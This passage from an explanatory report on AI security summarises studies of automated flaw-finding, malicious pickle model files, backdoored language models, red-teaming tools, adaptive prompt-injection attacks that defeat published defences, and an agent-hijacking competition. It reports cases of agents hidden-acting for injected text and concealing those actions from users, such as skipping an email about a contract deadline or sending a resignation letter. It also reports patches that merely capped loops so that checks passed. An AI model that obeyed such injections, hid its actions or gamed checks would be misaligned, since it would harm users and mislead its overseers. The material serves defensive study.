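| CodeQL and Coverity, two static analysers | 24% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 judging reports without tools | 28% | 86% |
| IRIS, which uses a model to write CodeQL's rules and check its reports | 46% | 85% |
| vEcho, an agent that can search the project | 65% | 60% |

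The figures for IRIS come from its own developers, who used an older model. Most of vEcho's gain in precision came from letting the model investigate. When the researchers removed the model's tools and its memory of earlier findings, the share of false reports rose from 60% to 85%.

Results on active projects are worse. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested seven model-based tools and four traditional ones on 265 known flaws and then on 24 active open-source projects. They examined a sample of 6,442 warnings from the active projects and classified 5,896 of them, about 92%, as false. Both kinds of tool had very high rates of false reports. This is expected because most of the code in an active project is sound, which gives a tool more chances to raise a false warning than a true one.

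### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the largest experiment on automated flaw-finding, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, looking for flaws in open-source C and Java software and writing patches. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that no model could have seen them in training.

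Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, counts 25 unplanted flaws, 12 of them patched.

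DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, or a correct verdict on a scanner's report. Several teams often submitted the same flaw, so each distinct flaw cost much more. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That total, which also covers patches, comes to about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws that DARPA counted.

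To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63: 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 that this fuzzer missed. In 15 of those cases, the system had information about which code had recently changed, so the model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Models also helped where an input had to follow a complicated format or survive decompression.

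Engineering problems made the teams miss many flaws they could have found. The compiled test programs for one project, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some of the systems. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded the right answer.

The teams' systems also had to classify 13 reports from static analysers as valid or invalid, and 8 of the reports were valid. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's assessment got 10 and 9 right, barely better than the 8 they would have got by marking every report valid.

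Patches need particular care because automatic checks can miss wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked them to fix the flaws. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. For instance, some agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing its cause. The winning team's system did better in the competition itself, where about 84% of its patches were correct.

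### CyberGym and ExploitGym

CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. In the main test, an agent gets a written description of a flaw and the code from before it was fixed, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. GPT-5 had the best result in the 2025 study, succeeding on 22% of a sample of 300 flaws. That score is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Developers of newer models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, have since used CyberGym in their own evaluations.

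Two of the study's findings matter more for interpreting newer scores. An agent using GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the flaws when given a description of each flaw, but only 3.5% without one. A high score on the main test therefore shows that an agent can confirm a flaw someone has already described, which is easier than finding it. Different agents also succeeded on different flaws. Four agents that all used GPT-4.1 triggered 18.4% between them, nearly twice as many as the best one alone, so a company may gain more from running a second agent than from running the first one again.

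A later benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), begins where CyberGym's main test ends. The agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. With their safeguards switched off, leading models succeeded in a substantial minority of cases, including some where common defences were active. Companies often postpone fixing a crash because it looks too hard to exploit, and this result makes that riskier.

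### InfraScope: searching AI software for known flaws

Most of these benchmarks use general software. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that developers use to train models, run them and connect them to tools. It surveys 688 such projects on GitHub, more than half of them for building agents. Many projects do the same jobs with separately written code. For example, six of seven popular training frameworks could resume interrupted training from a saved checkpoint.

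Different teams that write the same function may make the same mistake. The researchers collected 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects, 232 of them with enough detail to show how they arose. Four types in particular recurred across projects.

| Recurring flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests can use up a model server's memory or computing time | 16 | 4 | Limit the size and number of requests |
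| Users can get around access checks | 13 | 4 | Check authorization on every request |
| The server fetches any web address a user supplies, including internal ones | 11 | 7 | Allow only approved addresses |
| Loading a model file can run code hidden in it | 9 | 5 | Use a format that holds only data |

One of the model-loading flaws was in LLaMA-Factory, a popular program for adapting language models. Users of its web page can choose an adapter, a small file that modifies a model. LLaMA-Factory passed the user's choice through a series of function calls to a loading routine that could run code in the file. Anyone who could make the program load a malicious adapter could take control of the server.

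Another training program, ms-swift, had the same flaw in different code. Its web page wrote the user's choice into a command line and started a separate program, which loaded the adapter. A search for code resembling LLaMA-Factory's would find little in ms-swift, because different people wrote it. A static analyser that follows function calls could also miss the flaw, because no function call connects the web page's code to the separate program.

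Dong and colleagues found the flaw in ms-swift with InfraScope, a system of three agents that searches for the cause of a known flaw. The first agent describes the original flaw in general terms, here as a user-controlled model path that reaches an unsafe loader without a check. It also sorts the files of the examined project by function. The second agent inspects the files whose function matches, then the files that call them or that they call. It keeps notes outside the model's limited working memory so that it does not repeat searches or forget ideas it has ruled out. The third agent checks each suspicion against the code and, when it is safe, tests it in an isolated copy of the project.

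The researchers gave InfraScope 8 known flaws and had it search 20 projects for similar ones. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which received the same flaws and instruction. They also tested Vulnhalla, which uses a model to filter CodeQL's reports. The experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025.

| Tool | Reports | Real flaws | Precision | Recall within the pool | Tokens used |
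|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 77% | 35% | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 36% | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 14% | 15 million |

InfraScope found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code did, while using about a seventh of the tokens and giving reviewers half as many reports to read. The work, including a separate search of the agent program OpenClaw, uncovered more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. When the researchers wrote the paper, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and 4 had CVE records.

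The recall figures are less reliable. The researchers pooled the tools' reports, judged each one by hand and counted 69 real flaws. The three tools' successes add up to only 59, so at least 10 of the flaws must have come from another source, perhaps longer runs. The pool also leaves out flaws that nobody found, so true recall was probably below 35%.

Most of InfraScope's seven false reports came from misunderstanding who was allowed to do what. For example, it reported that a feature of the robot simulator IsaacSim ran code supplied by the user, but the feature was meant to do that. Testing in an isolated copy could not correct this mistake, because the code did run. A design review that states who may do what would give an agent the missing information.

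Most of the flaws that InfraScope missed were in files it never opened, because the researchers limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. When they raised the limit for the speech program GPT-SoVITS, InfraScope found the flaws it had missed there, but only after the eighth round and at about three times the cost. A company that uses such a tool should therefore record which files the tool inspected as well as what it reported.

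### From a benchmark to a release check

A scanner's benchmark score may not predict how well it works on a company's own code, because planted flaws can be easier to find or fix than real ones. Some of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them. The organisers also made many of the flaws in C code easy to trigger because they wanted to test patching.

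Testing on real flaws avoids this problem, but a model may already have been trained on them. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured the effect by including 20% of the test cases in a model's additional training, which raised its F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one methodological problem in each. Leaked test data was among the common problems.

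Wang and colleagues checked whether models do better on CyberGym flaws they may have seen in training, by comparing results on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models tested, but few of the flaws were recent enough for the comparison. GPT-4.1 triggered 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones, a gap that could be chance or a real advantage on familiar code. *vEcho* removed project names and CVE numbers from its test set, but a model might still recognise the code.

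A benchmark's list of known flaws is usually incomplete. In tests on the 120 Java flaws, vEcho found 37 others that the benchmark's makers had not listed. Jiang and colleagues counted these as false reports to keep the comparison with IRIS fair, so vEcho's precision was higher than the table shows. The 37 extra flaws also show that the total number in those projects was unknown, so vEcho's 65% recall applies only to the listed flaws.

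Benchmarks also favour flaws that are easy to confirm automatically. CyberGym covers memory errors that a sanitizer can detect. InfraScope started from eight flaws, none of which was an access-control bypass or a way to exhaust a server, although these were the two largest groups in the researchers' survey. The support assistant's order lookup returns any order the model requests. This is an access-control flaw, so neither benchmark shows how likely a scanner is to find it.

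A company can get a more relevant estimate from its own history. It can run the scanner on versions of its product from just before past security fixes and count how often the scanner reports the faulty line. Running it on the fixed versions as well shows whether the report disappears, the comparison that the static analysers did so badly on. The sample will be small and contain only flaws that someone eventually found.

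## Experiments on model files and model behaviour

### How a model file can run code

The files for the sorting model the shop downloaded contain mostly weights, the numbers set during training. Some file formats can also hold instructions that the shop's computer runs when it opens the file.

The best-known format of this kind is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object step by step, for example by creating a list and putting numbers in it. A step can also call a Python function by name, because some objects need one, such as a model whose weights must be read from a second file. Pickle itself does not limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file loads, before anyone gives the model an input.

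Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this problem. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The program that reads it has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot embed a command for the program to run.

Pickle is still common. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained pickle files, and 21% offered no other format. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, where a program may still load it.

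*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes vulnerabilities that let a file run commands when someone loads it in Keras or Skops, two other systems for saving models. Those were mistakes in particular programs that their developers can correct, whereas pickle's ability to call functions is part of its design.

### How often scanners miss malicious files

People who need a pickle file can use a scanner or a restricted loader. A static scanner checks the functions that the file would call against a list of dangerous ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file in isolation and watches for suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection. A restricted loader calls only functions on a list of permitted ones. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, uses a restricted loader by default.

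Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. A year later, in *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five tools on 3,000 harmless files and 3,000 malicious ones they made themselves.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed, 2025 | Harmless files rejected, 2025 | Malicious files missed, 2026 | Harmless files rejected, 2026 |
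|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 11% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Static scanner | – | – | 0% | 94% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 48% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| PyTorch's default loader | Restricted loader | 0% | 38% | 32% | 2% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20% | – | – |

ModelScan did far better than ModelTracer in 2025 and far worse in 2026, mainly because the malicious files were different. ModelScan recognises functions on its list, and most of the 2025 files used those. ModelTracer watches for actions like starting another program. It missed many of the 2025 files because they only read or wrote other files, which it does not flag. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues built their files around functions that lists like ModelScan's leave out. A scanner's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how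 it will do against a new kind of attack.

The two studies also used different harmless files. Kellas and colleagues included models from libraries that need functions outside PyTorch's permitted list, while the 2026 study used popular text-generation models, which rarely need them. PyTorch's loader would have refused a model in 15% of a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. Some libraries avoid this by switching the restriction off. PickleBall, the loader Kellas and colleagues built, instead generates a permitted list for each library from that library's code. It loaded 80% of the harmless models, compared with 62% for PyTorch's loader.

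All the attacks in the 2026 study require the victim to install an extra package or download an extra file. PyTorch's loader blocked every file in two of the three attack types, so those attacks work only if the victim turns that protection off. In the third type, the extra package replaces a standard component that the loader trusts, and the loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 files. None of the five scanners on Hugging Face flagged an example of this type. The remedy is to treat packages that come with a model as untrusted software and check them separately.

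*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes malicious files that call little-known functions in common libraries. Most of the four scanners tested missed nearly all of them. When Pradhan and colleagues retested 57 of these files, PickleScan caught 7 and ModelScan none, but PyTorch's loader rejected all 57.

The tested files were made to evade scanners, so the results do not show what share of real malicious uploads gets through. They suggest, though, that a list of permitted functions is much safer than a list of forbidden ones. The shop should use a safetensors version of its sorting model if one exists. If not, it can load the pickle file once with the restricted loader, on an isolated machine that holds no secrets, and save the weights as safetensors.

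### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A safetensors file can still contain a harmful model. Someone who controls part of a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored sorting model might label any upload that contains a certain phrase as an ordinary receipt. A file scanner cannot find the backdoor because the file contains no malicious code, only numbers. Ordinary tests will also miss it unless one of them includes the trigger.

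Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner first uses prompts that make the model repeat some of this data. It then picks out distinctive phrases and measures how each one affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

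*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are the best detection figures here for a scanner that starts without knowing either the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But with only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the 95% bound for clean tests.

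Microsoft notes that the scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the shop could scan its sorting model but not the hosted model it rents. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover the triggers. They made this easier in one respect by assuming that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting a prompt never found one. These methods found other prompts that made the models misbehave, which shows that the models have a weakness but does not reveal the backdoor.

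A simpler method ranked about 24,000 candidate strings by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates. The experiment therefore shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger after guessing it. Guessing it is much harder, because testing 24,000 single words on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs, and testing every ordered pair of those words would take about 86 billion. Some backdoors have no trigger word. In one group of test models, the hidden behaviour was to write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

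Finding something close to the trigger may be enough to raise suspicion. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often activate a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a specially marked form of the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have had a useful clue but no proof.

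Companies that run a model themselves can also monitor its internal activity during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers almost perfectly distinguished normal operation from imminent misbehaviour in models with known backdoors. The method does not require finding the trigger, but nobody knows how well it would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

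The shop can limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. If the sorting model can only choose among a few labels, and the shop's code treats every upload as untrusted whatever its label, the backdoor can do little more than misfile a receipt.

### How automated red-teaming tools work

The hosted model is harder to contain, because the assistant depends on it to read customers' messages and request tools. Companies test this behaviour partly with automated red-teaming tools, such as the open-source garak, from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft.

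To test the support assistant, a tester connects the tool to the assistant's API and chooses a type of attack, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded file. The tester also defines what counts as success, such as the assistant requesting another customer's order. The tool takes an attack from its library or uses a language model to write one, sends it to the assistant and records the response. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. The tool repeats this many times and reports the success rate for each type of attack.

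A fixed library of attacks is easy to rerun after every change to the product, but it contains only attacks that someone has already thought of. Srivastava and colleagues cite a Chinese benchmark that exposed weaknesses English tests had missed, so a shop with Chinese-speaking customers should test in Chinese.

An adaptive attack uses the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle common to such attacks. The attacker proposes several candidate attacks, scores their effects, keeps the most promising and uses them to write new ones.

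A result applies only to the version tested. Evertz and colleagues found that a model's resistance to attack can differ between versions with the same name and between copies that store the weights at different precision. A report should therefore give the exact version.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can count failed attacks as successes or miss successful ones. When few attacks succeed, even a fairly accurate judge can greatly distort the measured success rate, as with scanners that look for rare flaws. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks on the assistant succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. It will report 9 real successes and about 20 false ones, a measured success rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%. If half the attacks had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 46%, close to the true rate of 50%.

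In the first case, a person could check all 29 reported successes in an afternoon. The missed success is harder to find because it is among 971 reported failures. Reviewing a random 100 of them would give only about a 10% chance of finding it.

Adaptive attacks make the problem worse because they can learn to fool the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model was supposed to make a target model produce a chosen phrase. Its score rose when it repeated a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. The high score was not evidence about the defence being tested, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

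When an attack counts as successful only if the model takes a particular action, code can check the record of tool requests without interpreting the model's text. These checks can still be wrong. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers in which an automated environment checked what the agent had done, and the environment made enough mistakes that human judges had to settle appeals.

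### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences in October 2025. Some defended against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model produce forbidden content. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

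Seven of the defences protect agents from prompt injection, and the researchers tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, files and other tools. An attacking model wrote injections, a second model scored the agent's responses, and this repeated for up to 800 attempts per case. The attack counted as successful on a case if any attempt worked. The table gives results for agents that use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard one from AgentDojo.

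| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Cases lost to the fixed attack | Cases lost to adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter trained to detect injections | 39% | 15% | 90% |
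| PIGuard | Filter trained to detect injections | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | Filter trained to detect injections | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool requests | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON would look perfect in a test that used only the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, showed the same contrast with no added defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of cases.

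The other five defences also failed. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but adaptive attacks had a success rate of 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether a model still repeats a secret word after reading suspect text. The researchers bypassed it every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. Among the jailbreak defences, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model.

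These defences failed because their designers had prepared for known attacks. Many successful injections did not look like attacks. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A filter that blocked every such sentence would also block many legitimate documents.

The attackers had some advantages that real ones may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters they could see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. But the search rarely needed all 800 attempts. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. A strict limit on attempts would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, unless the attacker could practise on another copy of the system.

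People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in the human contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours the people as a group, because many of them attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Still, a company that relies only on automated attacks will probably miss some that a skilled person could find.

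### The agent-hijacking competition

A larger competition tested how well leading models resist prompt injection without added filters. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

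Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

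To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The injected text made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have seen a normal summary and missed the deadline. Code checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model judged whether the reply hid them.

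Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The rates for Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). All these models date from 2025, so the figures do not cover the best current ones.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more to its security than its general ability. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore needs security test results as well as capability scores.

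The 0.5% rate and the 71% to 99% in the table above measure different things. The competition's rates are the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded, and many attempts came from beginners or people trying out ideas. The AgentDojo rates are the percentage of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so more attempts would probably have produced more.

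The conditions also made attacks easier than they usually are in practice, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation, whereas a real attacker might be able to send several messages. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some received more effort than others.

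To see whether attacks transferred between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

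The transfer results show that an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on a product built with another, so a company that rents its model gets less protection from limiting attempts on its product than it might expect. Attacks that have beaten the most resistant models are the most useful for the company's own tests, because a test set collected from weak models could make a stronger model look almost invulnerable.

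Many attacks did not work every time, even on the model they had originally worked on, so a team fixing a flaw should repeat the attack several times before and after the fix.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models, since developers can train their models to resist old attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes rounds held through August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty, which pays people for successful injections against agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should give a better picture of complete products, since the competition mostly tested models without the protections that companies add.

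Readers of a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, can interpret an injection rate only if they know the number of attempts, whether the attacks were adaptive, and whether safeguards were on. The rate can depend heavily on the attack. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, had rates of 0% and 75% under different attacks.

### OpenAI's automated attacks on Atlas

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, includes an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Any email or web page the agent opens may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent.

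The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and can repeat this several times before submitting a final version. Training rewards it for successful attacks, so it improves. It also has an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

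In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

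OpenAI used the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users, and to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It did not publish success rates before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The agent may also have learned to resist this attacker better than others. MetaSecAlign's results show how large that gap can be, although OpenAI reduces it by continuing to train the attacker. The company expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be completely solved.

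### Filters, training and limits on the agent

Filters and training both reduce the number of successful attacks. For one task in Nasr and colleagues' contest for human attackers, a filter called MELON cut the success rate per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten attempts would have had a 69% chance of at least one success without MELON and a 4% chance with it. With 500 attempts, the chance would have been 87% even with MELON. Other filters did worse. Human attackers succeeded more often against several models with PromptGuard on than with it off, perhaps because different people attacked the two versions.

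Training has also produced large improvements. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A lower rate protects users from careless attackers and makes attacks harder for skilled ones, but it doesn't limit what a successful attack can do.

Filters also interfere with ordinary work. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with either the Protect AI filter or PIGuard on, compared with 74% without a filter. A company could set a filter to block less, but it would then probably miss more attacks.

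The alternative is to limit what the agent can do after reading untrusted text. In one such design, the system decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot add a tool request. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most cases. They warn that the designs suit only some tasks. An agent told to "do what this email asks", for example, cannot choose its tools before reading the email.

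Limits are also less effective when the agent's normal work requires the harmful action. The competition's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions of this kind. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so least privilege would not have protected the contract deadline. A fixed choice of tools also would not prevent an injection from changing what the agent writes.

Asking the user to confirm such actions can help, and OpenAI designed its agent to ask before important steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites it does not need and to give it specific tasks. But people who see many confirmation requests may approve them without reading closely, and the competition showed that an agent's own account of what it did can be misleading. The shop's code should therefore show the customer details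 taken directly from the tool request.

For the support assistant, the evidence favours starting with limits, such as the token that restricts the order lookup to the signed-in customer's orders. The shop can then add a filter and choose a well-trained model to protect what the limits leave exposed, such as the customer's own details and the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

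## Access controls and experiments that attack them

Besides prompt injection, an outsider can reach another customer's order by stealing a partner's API key, changing the order number in a request or opening a thousand accounts. The shop needs a different control against each.

### One request from a partner

Suppose a partner that sells garden furniture has built the support assistant into its website. Maria, a customer, signs in and asks when order 5002 will arrive. The partner's server sends her question to the assistant's API with the partner's API key and a signed statement that the user is Maria.

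The shop's server first authenticates the caller by looking up which partner holds the key, then checking the signature on the statement about Maria. The server turns away callers who have no key, but it can't detect a copied key, because a thief sends the same string as the partner. If the partner signs its statements with a separate secret, though, a thief who has only the key cannot pose as Maria.

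The server then checks the key's expiry date and its scope, which is the list of operations the key permits. The partner's key might allow reading orders but not changing addresses or issuing refunds. Someone who stole the key could read order data but not redirect a parcel. Scope covers only types of operation, so it does not determine which orders the partner or its customers may read.

Object-level authorization checks whether the caller has permission to access a particular record. Suppose Maria changes the number in her request to 5003, an order that belongs to Tom. She has signed in, her key has not expired, and it allows her to read orders. If the server searches only by order number, it will return Tom's name, address and purchases. It can prevent this by also requiring that the order belong to Maria, in which case the search will find nothing.

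Programmers have to include this condition everywhere the product reads orders, such as the search page, the monthly export and the tool that the model calls. Forgetting it in one place is enough to expose everyone's orders. Long random order numbers are harder to guess, but they appear in emails and on receipts, so they can't replace the condition.

A rate limit and a spending cap restrict how much a caller can do. The rate limit slows a thief down but doesn't stop a patient one. The spending cap blocks a key once its requests have cost a set amount. If each question costs the shop 2 cents, a thief who sends one every second will run up about $3,500 over a weekend. With a cap of $100 a day, the key stops working after 83 minutes. But the thief can then use up the partner's budget every morning, leaving the partner's customers without answers for the rest of the day. An alert set well below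 the cap gives the shop time to replace the key before the budget runs out.

The shop can also limit what a reply reveals. Maria needs a delivery date, so the order lookup can leave out her payment details and the staff's notes about her, and the model then can't repeat them. The server should give the same "not found" reply for Tom's order as for an order that doesn't exist, since a different reply would show which order numbers are real. Limiting what each reply reveals does little to stop someone from collecting millions of permitted replies.

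Finally, the server logs the time, the partner, the customer, the order number and whether it allowed the request. Logging doesn't block requests by itself, but it can show that one customer asked for 400 consecutive order numbers. Logs can also leak secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to remove keys, cookies and signed web addresses from their logs and keep the identifiers needed to trace a request.

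### Long-lived keys and short-lived credentials

An ordinary API key works from any computer until someone cancels it. Programmers copy such keys into code, settings files and chat messages, and every copy works as well as the original.

The alternative is a short-lived credential tied to a workload, meaning a particular program running in a particular place. When the partner's program starts, its cloud platform issues a signed statement identifying it. The program sends this statement to the shop's identity service, which returns a credential that works for perhaps 15 minutes and only for the assistant's API. The program repeats the exchange before the credential expires. The programmer never handles a permanent key, so can't leave one in the code by mistake.

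Short lifetimes protect against leaked copies of the credential much better than against an intruder. A stolen copy works for at most 15 minutes, but a thief who takes over the partner's server can keep requesting new credentials. The arrangement also requires both companies to support it. A small partner that uses basic web hosting may have no platform to confirm its program's identity, so the shop may have to give the partner a narrowly scoped key and replace it regularly.

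Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. Where possible, they prefer that each user grant the agent access, rather than have it use a shared administrator's key. The agent then has the rights of the user it works for instead of the administrator's.

### What a rate limit allows

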